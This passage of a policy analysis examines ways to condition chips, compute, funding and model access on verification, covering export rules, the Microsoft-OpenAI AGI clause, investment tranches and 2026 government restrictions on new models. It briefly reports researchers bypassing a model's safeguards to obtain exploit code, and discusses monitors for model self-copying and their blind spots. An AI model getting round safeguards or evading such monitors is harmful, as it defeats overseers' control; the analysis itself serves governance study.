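That threshold equals about 750 H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, just under the hypothetical deal's limit. The rule adds together data centres that pool their work over a network, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between two connected buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a restricted customer after the chips arrive.

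Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is treated as knowing about a prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The burden of proof therefore falls on the party that wants the resource, as it would under escrow. Suppliers must also keep records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

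The November rule covers conduct that the January laboratory test does not, but it leaves much of the checking to companies that profit from the sale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. A provider has little reason to look closely at the ownership of a customer that size unless the expected penalty exceeds the profit.

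Even a conscientious provider can see little of what its customers compute. It knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it usually has no reason to read the customer's code or data, and encryption may prevent it from doing so. The November rule exempts computing used exclusively to recommend products or content. To confirm that a customer qualifies, someone would need to see its software, because a company such as ByteDance could plausibly run both recommendation systems and large language models.

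### Requiring proof before a large training run

A provider could instead refuse large amounts of compute until the customer proved that it had met agreed conditions, but this remains a proposal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's notification scheme is a modest version, because the provider confirms only that the developer gave notice of the planned run.

The US government set related conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes special authorisations for data centre operators, each with conditions on access and security. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows how well those conditions would have worked.

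Here is how a stronger arrangement might work for the compute limit in the hypothetical deal:

1. The developer books 6.9 million chip-hours, about enough for one run at the limit, and gives the provider a certificate from the named verifier.
2. The provider asks the verifier whether the certificate is genuine, current and valid for this run.
3. The provider releases a quarter of the chip-hours and reports the metered use to the verifier.
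4. The verifier adds this to the developer's use at other providers. If the total and the other conditions are in order, it approves the next quarter.

Like a bank under a letter of credit, the cloud provider would check a document without judging the developer, so its commercial interest would matter less. The provider could also stop a run halfway, which a chip exporter can't do after delivery.

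The running total addresses the problem of developers splitting their work among several clouds, but only if every provider takes part. If only one provider demanded certificates, it would lose customers to the others. Providers would also need protection from lawsuits for following a mistaken instruction to stop, since interrupting a large run could waste millions of dollars.

### Other suppliers and smugglers

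A buyer that can't get American chips may turn to Nvidia's Chinese competitors, such as Huawei or Cambricon. In February Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, warned that Chinese chipmakers could disrupt the global AI industry over the long term. Nvidia would benefit if that argument led to more exports, but Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports do suggest that China wants to do without American chips.

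A refusal hurts a buyer less when there is another supplier, just as it hurts a developer less when there is another investor. But chip smuggling suggests that the harm to buyers is still large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers if a legal substitute were nearly as good.

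Inspection may push buyers towards other suppliers. Engadget reports that Chinese officials feared the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States. The January rule excludes laboratories under Chinese control, so the buyer has no part in choosing the tester. A second test at the destination by a laboratory the buyer trusts could ease that suspicion without weakening the first test.

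Smuggling also shows the limits of a border check, because smugglers never apply for a licence and the laboratory never sees their chips. The earlier evidence from Philippine customs suggests that stricter checks on one route can push the largest evaders onto another. BIS responded in November by requiring licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely transit points. US-based companies are exempt there but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

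Informants may find what inspections miss. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. On a fine of 50 million dollars, that would be 5 to 15 million, probably enough to tempt a member of a smuggling ring to inform. An investor could offer a similar reward to anyone who reported undeclared chips at the developer.

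### Political discretion

A buyer can pass every check and still be refused. BIS reviews each H200 application individually, and foreign policy affects its wider decisions. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that when the Commerce Department eased the rules for the UAE, it cited the country's support for the US war against Iran and its importance as a trading partner. Congress may also override case-by-case decisions. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders agreed to attach to the same defence package, would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months.

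Governments have good reasons to keep some discretion. An export decision depends heavily on whether a country is likely to go to war or tolerate smuggling, which no laboratory can certify. A licensing officer may also hold intelligence that the government can't disclose. But a buyer that expects politics to decide the outcome has less reason to spend money on compliance, just as Iran had less reason to observe the nuclear agreement's limits after the United States left it.

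The January rule separates the licence from the shipment, which suggests a workable compromise. A resource holder could use its discretion once, when it decides whether to deal with a developer, and then commit to releasing each batch of chips when the verifier's certificate arrives. It could keep a right to stop deliveries in an emergency if the contract defined "emergency" and required compensation for a developer that had done nothing wrong.

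## Releasing funds and contractual rights

Investors in AI developers already attach release conditions to sums far larger than the 100 million dollars in the hypothetical deal. These contracts are only a partial precedent, because their published conditions concern revenue, computing capacity or technical progress and have little to do with safety. The best-documented case is a clause that made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most human work at least as well as people.

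### What the AGI clause made checkable

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology. Their contract became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

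Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved AGI. An outsider could have checked only whether the board had made a declaration. The board was also judging a claim that would free its own company from obligations to Microsoft, its largest partner.

Willison quotes a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. An accountant could confirm that OpenAI had earned $100 billion, but the reported test was whether its systems could earn it, which is a forecast. In ISO/IEC's terms, a verifier could only validate that forecast as plausible. The threshold made commercial sense because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could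 pay it in full, but it had little to do with intelligence, since a company can make enormous profits from unremarkable technology.

The companies changed the procedure again in October 2025, so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products ran through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision.

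| Version | What changed the parties' rights | Who decided | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Whether the board had declared AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not reported | Past profits, but not the ability to earn more |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel agrees | The panel | Whether the panel had ruled |
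| April 2026 | Fixed dates and a cap on payments | Nobody | The date and the sum paid |

None of these versions made Microsoft's rights depend on safety. OpenAI's safety record would not have counted toward the AGI test, so it could have met the test with a dangerous model. The October announcement mentions safety once, where it gives Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but it does not state who would decide which guardrails were appropriate.

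Under the same terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. These thresholds resemble the first condition in the hypothetical deal, but the announcement does not state a figure or name a verifier.

When OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit arm, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have gone to court to oppose the plan. He told Fortune that he would not, and that his office had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". An official who can block a transaction has leverage over a developer, but a verifier would need a more detailed commitment than that phrase to decide whether the developer passes or fails.

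### Why a panel can't supply a missing definition

The panel addressed one weakness of the earlier terms, which gave OpenAI the final word on its own claim. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. They did have a private definition, since their joint statement in February (OpenAI, 2026) said "the contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged.

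If the panel had received the 2019 wording, it would first have had to decide which humans the system must outperform, whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages, and whether physical work counts.

A hypothetical economy shows how much depends on those choices. Routine office work makes up 35 per cent of jobs and 30 per cent of wages, and the new system does it better than anyone. Professional work makes up 25 per cent of jobs and 40 per cent of wages, and the system beats the average professional but not the best. Physical work makes up the rest, and the system can't do any of it. The table gives the share of work at which the system outperforms humans.

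| Who the system must outperform | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers, in all work | 60% | 70% |
| The best workers, in all work | 35% | 30% |
| The best workers, in non-physical work only | 58% | 43% |

If "most" means more than half, the system is AGI in three of the six cells and not in the other three. Panel members could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. More expertise in AI would not help them, because the companies left more than one meaning open and the panel would have to choose between them.

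Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day, so vagueness alone doesn't make a clause useless. But judges have many earlier cases to guide them, while the AGI panel would have been deciding its question for the first and perhaps only time. The panel could have ended a dispute, which would have helped both companies, but neither could have predicted its decision or planned around it.

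The uncertainty mattered because so much money depended on the ruling. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft receives 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue from its products. If that revenue were 50 billion dollars a year, a ruling one year earlier would save OpenAI about 10 billion dollars. Each company would therefore have had a strong reason to press for experts who shared its reading of the definition.

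The companies could have named the tasks, the workers to compare the system with and the pass mark, which would have given the panel something it could verify. OpenAI might then have trained a model to do well on the named tasks and little else, so the panel would also have needed some tasks that OpenAI had not seen. The investor in the hypothetical deal faces the same choice between loose wording, such as "adequate safeguards", and specific criteria.

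### Fixed dates in place of a test

In April 2026, two months after calling the AGI process unchanged, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped it. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies could now license them too.

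The cap is 38 billion dollars, according to a report by The Information cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. If the cap covers only payments made at the 20 per cent rate, OpenAI would reach it after 190 billion dollars of sales. An accountant can check that total without having to decide what intelligence is.

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in the article The Irish Times carried, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The companies had reasons to renegotiate besides the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

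Replacing a vague test with a date works when the parties mainly want to divide money. Microsoft and OpenAI could give up the AGI test because they only needed to know when the payments would stop, not whether AGI had arrived. An investor who wants a developer to secure its weights can't use a date instead, because a payment due on 1 January whatever the developer does would be easy to check but wouldn't depend on security.

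### Money paid in stages

Several of the largest investments in an AI developer depend on later events, as Anthropic's October 2026 application to list its shares shows. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts filed with the application. The last column below is an inference from the type of trigger, because the published accounts of these terms name no outside verifier.

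| Source of funds | Amount | Trigger | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in $5 billion tranches | Computing-capacity milestones | Amazon and Anthropic, from their own records |
| Google | $30 billion | Revenue targets, if Google applies them | Anthropic's accountants and auditor |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | Rent on chips falls due each quarter | Broadcom and Anthropic, from the lease |

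No trigger in the table concerns safety. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the units of capacity, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to receiving the next payment. The withheld passages could also contain other conditions.

Press reports give conflicting totals for Amazon's investment, partly because they count the same commitment at different stages. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which uses Amazon's quarterly report, Amazon had invested $18 billion by 30 June 2026. The last $5 billion came from a $20 billion facility, leaving the $15 billion shown in the table. Mint's *Explained* describes the capacity milestones that release it.

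Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If the milestones count capacity on that cloud, Amazon can easily check them against its own records. But it could then delay its own payment by delivering chips late. A well-drafted contract would treat a milestone as met if Amazon caused the delay, but the redactions make it impossible to know whether this one does.

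A contract with a revenue target has to define revenue, even if the target seems safer because an auditor already examines a listed company's accounts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that such partners' fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and that Anthropic records them as a cost.

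Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.29 billion, or about $13.6 billion after subtracting only the $2.7 billion increase. A hypothetical target of $15 billion would therefore be met under one definition and missed under the other, even if nobody disputed the accounts. Google also sells competing models, so it has some influence over how quickly Anthropic's revenue through Google's cloud grows.

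An investor and a developer could also bypass a safety milestone by agreeing that a second investment, without the milestone, can replace the first. Google has a similar option with Anthropic. It can buy up to $10 billion of shares when the company lists, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* explains that each dollar Google spends this way reduces the $20 billion of convertible notes (loans that can become shares) still available. If those notes were among the funds tied to revenue targets, Google could replace up to $10 billion of conditional funding with an ordinary purchase of shares.

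Broadcom more directly controls how Anthropic uses its funding. The funding comes through notes that pay the rent on chips an Anthropic subsidiary leases from Broadcom. Anthropic can never draw the notes as cash, so nobody has to check afterwards whether it spent the money on something else. But once the chips are installed, they can still run any kind of work.

The notes also include a milder penalty than withholding funds. Rijo reports that they normally carry 9 per cent interest, but 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". On $1 billion of notes, the difference is $40 million a year. A lender could similarly charge a higher rate while a developer was failing a safety check. A false alarm would then harm the developer less than if it lost the whole loan, but a developer could also choose to pay the higher rate and ignore the safety condition.

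Tranches of this size could in principle carry a safety condition. Under the earlier incentive formula and the usual error rates, one $5 billion payment would deter violations worth up to $2.5 billion if the developer couldn't replace the money. Anthropic could probably replace much of it. Its May 2026 round raised $65 billion, although backers had already committed $15 billion of that, according to GIC (2026), one of the investors. Anthropic also made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

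Amazon and Google would also have to want such a condition. They earn money when Anthropic uses more computing power, and an adverse safety finding might require it to use less. A funder that doesn't sell chips would have less reason to overlook a failure, but few such funders can offer $5 billion.

### Insurance and grants

Insurers can withhold cover much as investors can withhold money. In offshore construction, the insurer of a risky operation, such as towing a platform out to sea, often requires approval from an independent marine warranty surveyor. The surveyor checks the vessel, the equipment and the weather limits, then issues a certificate. If the operation goes ahead without the certificate, the insurer may not have to pay for an accident. This established practice is a partial precedent for AI.

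An insurer could similarly require an outside test of an AI developer's security before a policy took effect. But the threat of losing cover might be weak. Suppose a policy costs 7 million dollars a year and pays 500 million after an accident that has a 1 per cent annual chance. The expected payout is 5 million a year, so a developer that cared only about expected profit would be better off without the policy.

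An insurer's refusal to cover a developer matters more if customers or the law require the developer to have insurance, or if one large claim could bankrupt it. Even then, the insurer bears losses only up to the policy's limit, so it would have little reason to pay for a more thorough inspection aimed at catastrophes that would cost many times more.

A grant-maker could pay a second instalment only after an outside reviewer had examined the work funded by the first, much as aid agencies pay for verified results. This suits work with a definite product, such as a security tool that the reviewer can run. It is harder to apply to open-ended research, because an honest team may spend a year on a promising idea that fails.

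### A funding gate that runs automatically

A 2026 proposal for AI safety philanthropy would have machines make the release decision. Its starting point is that donors newly enriched by companies such as Anthropic may soon have more money than they can give away wisely, while applicants have a reason to present ordinary work as safety research. The proposed gate would work as follows:

1. The donor puts the money in escrow.
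2. Each of the laboratory's chips gets a universal identity, backed by hardware sensors and measurements of its power use, so that no cluster stays off the books.
3. The laboratory supplies a zero-knowledge proof that its compute records meet the conditions.
4. A program in a protected area of the hardware watches the model for forbidden acts, such as unauthorised access to another system or an attempt to copy itself.
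5. If the chip records don't match or the model commits a forbidden act, a decentralised network stops the funding within milliseconds.

Under the proposal, laboratories that joined would get larger, earlier payments and cheaper insurance. It describes the hardware as early-stage but presents policy as the main obstacle. That seems too optimistic, because cryptographic proofs of training work only for small models so far, and nobody yet has a complete method for finding undeclared chips.

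One objection is that the proposal confuses two kinds of funding. Philanthropic grants for AI safety mostly go to universities, nonprofits and small research teams, while the leading laboratories pay for their own safety work out of revenue. Requiring verification before grants are released therefore wouldn't affect the money used to build the most powerful models. On this view, compute verification is very promising, but mainly as a tool for governments that regulate frontier development.

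The reply is right that a donor has little leverage over a large developer. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to computing suppliers. A company of that size is unlikely to open all its data centres to inspection for a grant of a few million dollars. A small nonprofit might accept inspection, but it may rent only a handful of chips, so the monitoring could cost more than the research.

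Investors can use such a gate as well as governments. Amazon could attach one to its $5 billion tranches, and several investors could agree on a common version. But an investor can bind only the developers that sign its contract, while a government can impose the same rule on developers that don't need outside money and can search for undeclared chips.

The automatic check also leaves out much of what a safety donor wants to know. Compute records might prove that a team used a million chip-hours on a program labelled "interpretability" (the study of how models work internally), but not that the experiments were well designed or taught anyone anything. A team could disguise ordinary work by running pointless experiments alongside it and still pass every automatic check. Someone who understands the research would have to read it to judge its quality.

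The list of forbidden acts also has gaps. A program can detect that a model copied a file of weights, but it may not be able to distinguish an authorised backup from an escape. Whoever writes the list must think of each harmful act in advance, because one left off the list would not stop the payment. The program would not detect that managers had pressed staff to approve a release, or that a safeguard met its specification but was inadequate.

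Even rare errors would add up if automated checks were frequent. If the gate checked a laboratory once a minute and each check had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, an honest laboratory would have about a 41 per cent chance of losing its funding at least once in a year, assuming the errors were independent. A person would then have to examine the evidence and restart the payments while salaries were overdue, so the system would still depend on human judgement.

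Stopping payments within milliseconds would achieve very little, because a laboratory paid every three months already has the last payment, and blocking the next one does not halt a model that is misbehaving now. The laboratory needs a separate control that can immediately cut off the model's access to tools and networks. The escrow agent can wait several days while a reviewer decides whether the alarm was real, provided that the next payment isn't due before then.

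## Releasing access to models

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, then lifted the restrictions within weeks, after tests and negotiations. These cases are only partial precedents for third-party verification, because government departments ran the checks, made the decisions and published no pass mark. Both cases concern a developer's permission to offer its own model. A customer that wants to use a restricted model needs separate permission, usually from the developer.

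### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access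 for everyone.

Anthropic complained that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass was real but gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the administration never explained its own conclusion.

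Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the export-licensing bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that the order had not needed review by other departments.

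The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology, and another to stop goods reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power had previously been used to ban access worldwide. The order also contradicted BIS's earlier advice that remote access was not an export.

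Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers to reproduce some of the original's abilities. But export rules don't treat a finished program as source code just because an engineer could, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, and the restriction ended a week later. The government can therefore use even a doubtful legal power to hold back a model for a short time.

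The government lifted the export controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards. On 30 June a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for tests. An outsider can't tell which of these Lutnick required. A verifier could have tested the classifier, but a promise of future cooperation is little evidence of whether Fable 5 was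 safe to release. The settlement also burdened users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests.

### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the model to a small group of partners, without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026).

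Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But in a memo quoted by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it and the company had met officials. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026).

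The official was formally right. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any power to require licences. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route.

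| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices |
| Form | A licence requirement | A request |
| Known evidence | Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment | OpenAI's preview for officials and unpublished tests |
| Time until full public access | 19 days after the order | 13 days after the preview began |
| What preceded the end | A new classifier, CAISI tests and promises | CAISI tests, meetings and unspecified changes |

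The first column's time is for Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to selected partners.

### Requirements that nobody knew

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary system was compulsory licensing. Worse, he thought, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence, not even the administration. Ball was about to join OpenAI and has ties to Fathom, which promotes private verification, so he had an interest in the outcome.

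He expected the government to keep refusing general releases until it had a safety standard, but it approved both within weeks without publishing one. His complaint about the requirements has held up better. The White House declared its testing framework final on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It was still withholding the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

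Secrecy also weakens a developer's incentive to be careful. If a developer can't tell what counts as compliance, it may think refusal is about equally likely whatever it does, so the threat of refusal would do little to change its behavior.

There is still a good case for acting before all the facts are known, because hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 and a serious bypass can spread within hours. Suppose a suspension costs $20 million a day and prevents an attack that would cause $5 billion of harm. An 18-day suspension would cost $360 million, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of the attack were above 7.2 per cent. A three-day suspension would cost $60 million, which lowers the threshold to 1.2 per cent.

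These invented figures support suspending access quickly and briefly while the model is tested. In the Fable case, testers could have first checked whether older models could do the same things. If so, suspending Fable 5 alone would have protected very little, and a longer suspension would have needed other evidence of danger.

### Release powers in the European Union and China

The European Union doesn't require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a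 model's sale, have the model withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to use independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The developer chooses those evaluators, and the Commission decides whether to act on their findings.

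China also requires checks before release, but for somewhat different purposes. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Officials can question the company and test the service before they accept the filing. The company may do the assessment itself or hire a third party.

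A 2024 technical standard set numerical targets for companies. An assessor samples at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The last rule limits overcaution, which the American letters did not try to do. But the company compiles the test bank, so it can prepare for the questions. A service could also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That error rate may be tolerable for political or offensive content, but not for instructions on making weapons.

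| | When the authority acts | Who decides | Part played by outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June–July 2026 | Before or after release, case by case | Commerce Department or White House | Amazon reported the bypass, with no formal role |
| European Union | Mostly after release | European Commission | Commission experts, and evaluators whom developers hire |
| China | Before public service begins | Internet regulator | Optional help with the developer's assessment |

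An investor could copy China's published numerical targets and the EU's power to appoint its own experts.

### Who may use a restricted model

Anthropic's restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic chooses organisations that will use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. The US organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June operate and defend critical infrastructure. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it still limited access to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

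OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individual security professionals can apply by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for whole teams. OpenAI also invites some researchers to use more permissive models. It continues to check users after approval. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 include reviews of flagged accounts across several conversations, which can distinguish repeated misuse from security work that looks suspicious in a single exchange.

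Both programmes are in operation, but neither is third-party verification, because the developer selects the users, monitors them and can cancel their access. Public descriptions mention no outside body that reviews those decisions.

During the June restrictions, the US government took over part of this role by approving the list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A hospital or power company could therefore have lost access without breaking any rule. Under the June executive order, developers and officials would choose trusted partners together, but Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* noted that the order left the selection criteria for later.

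An identity check confirms who an applicant is, but not what the applicant will do with the model. A genuine security engineer may sell access, or a thief may steal the engineer's password. The verifier could check beforehand, for example, whether the organisation maintains the software it wants to test and whether it protects its accounts. Only later monitoring can show whether the organisation kept to defensive work.

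An outside verifier could also check the developer's selection of customers by comparing a random sample of them with the published criteria. It should sample rejected applicants too. In the hypothetical deal, the laboratory that promised model access competes with the developer, so it has a motive to find fault with the application.

### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages. It may first give hosted access to a few partners, then to the public, and publish the weights last. Each stage gives the developer evidence about misuse before more people get access.

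An early example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the largest version. The delay had limited effect because two students published a model of similar size in August. Withholding weights delays access less when others can soon reproduce the model.

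Publishing a model's weights requires stronger evidence of safety than offering hosted access, because the developer can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the file once others have copied it. Suppose either kind of release brings 10 million dollars of benefit if the model is safe and causes 50 million dollars of harm a month if it is dangerous. If the developer withdraws a dangerous hosted model after two months, the harm totals 100 million dollars. If the weights are published and the harm continues for five years, it totals 3 billion dollars.

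| | Harm if the model is dangerous | Highest acceptable chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | $100 million | About 9% |
| Published weights | $3 billion | About 0.3% |

The last column is the chance at which the expected benefit equals the expected harm. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 applicants were violators, as were just under 5 per cent of those the verifier approved. If the same figures described dangerous models, the verifier's approval would justify hosted access but not publication. For its approval to justify publishing the weights, the verifier would have to catch about 97 per cent of dangerous models, instead of 60 per cent, at the same false alarm rate.

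Months of safe public use of Fable 5 as a hosted model would be weak evidence about the risk of publishing its weights, because Fable 5 relies on classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers. Anyone who had the weights could run the underlying model without those classifiers, and would have something closer to Mythos 5.

A better test before publication is to alter the model as an attacker would. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks, and had outside experts review its method. OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. Attackers' methods will improve while the published weights stay the same, so a model that only just passes this test may fail it a year later. A condition for releasing weights should therefore require a margin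 below the threshold.

### Proposals for compulsory vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should block frontier models until they pass an independent evaluation by either CAISI or licensed private verifiers. He compares this to how the country vets medicines and cars. Ball also favours licensed private verifiers, but he wants them to audit the whole company and leaves open whether certification should be compulsory.

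The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, takes a narrower approach. It requires a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill with a similar reporting deadline. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable"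 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

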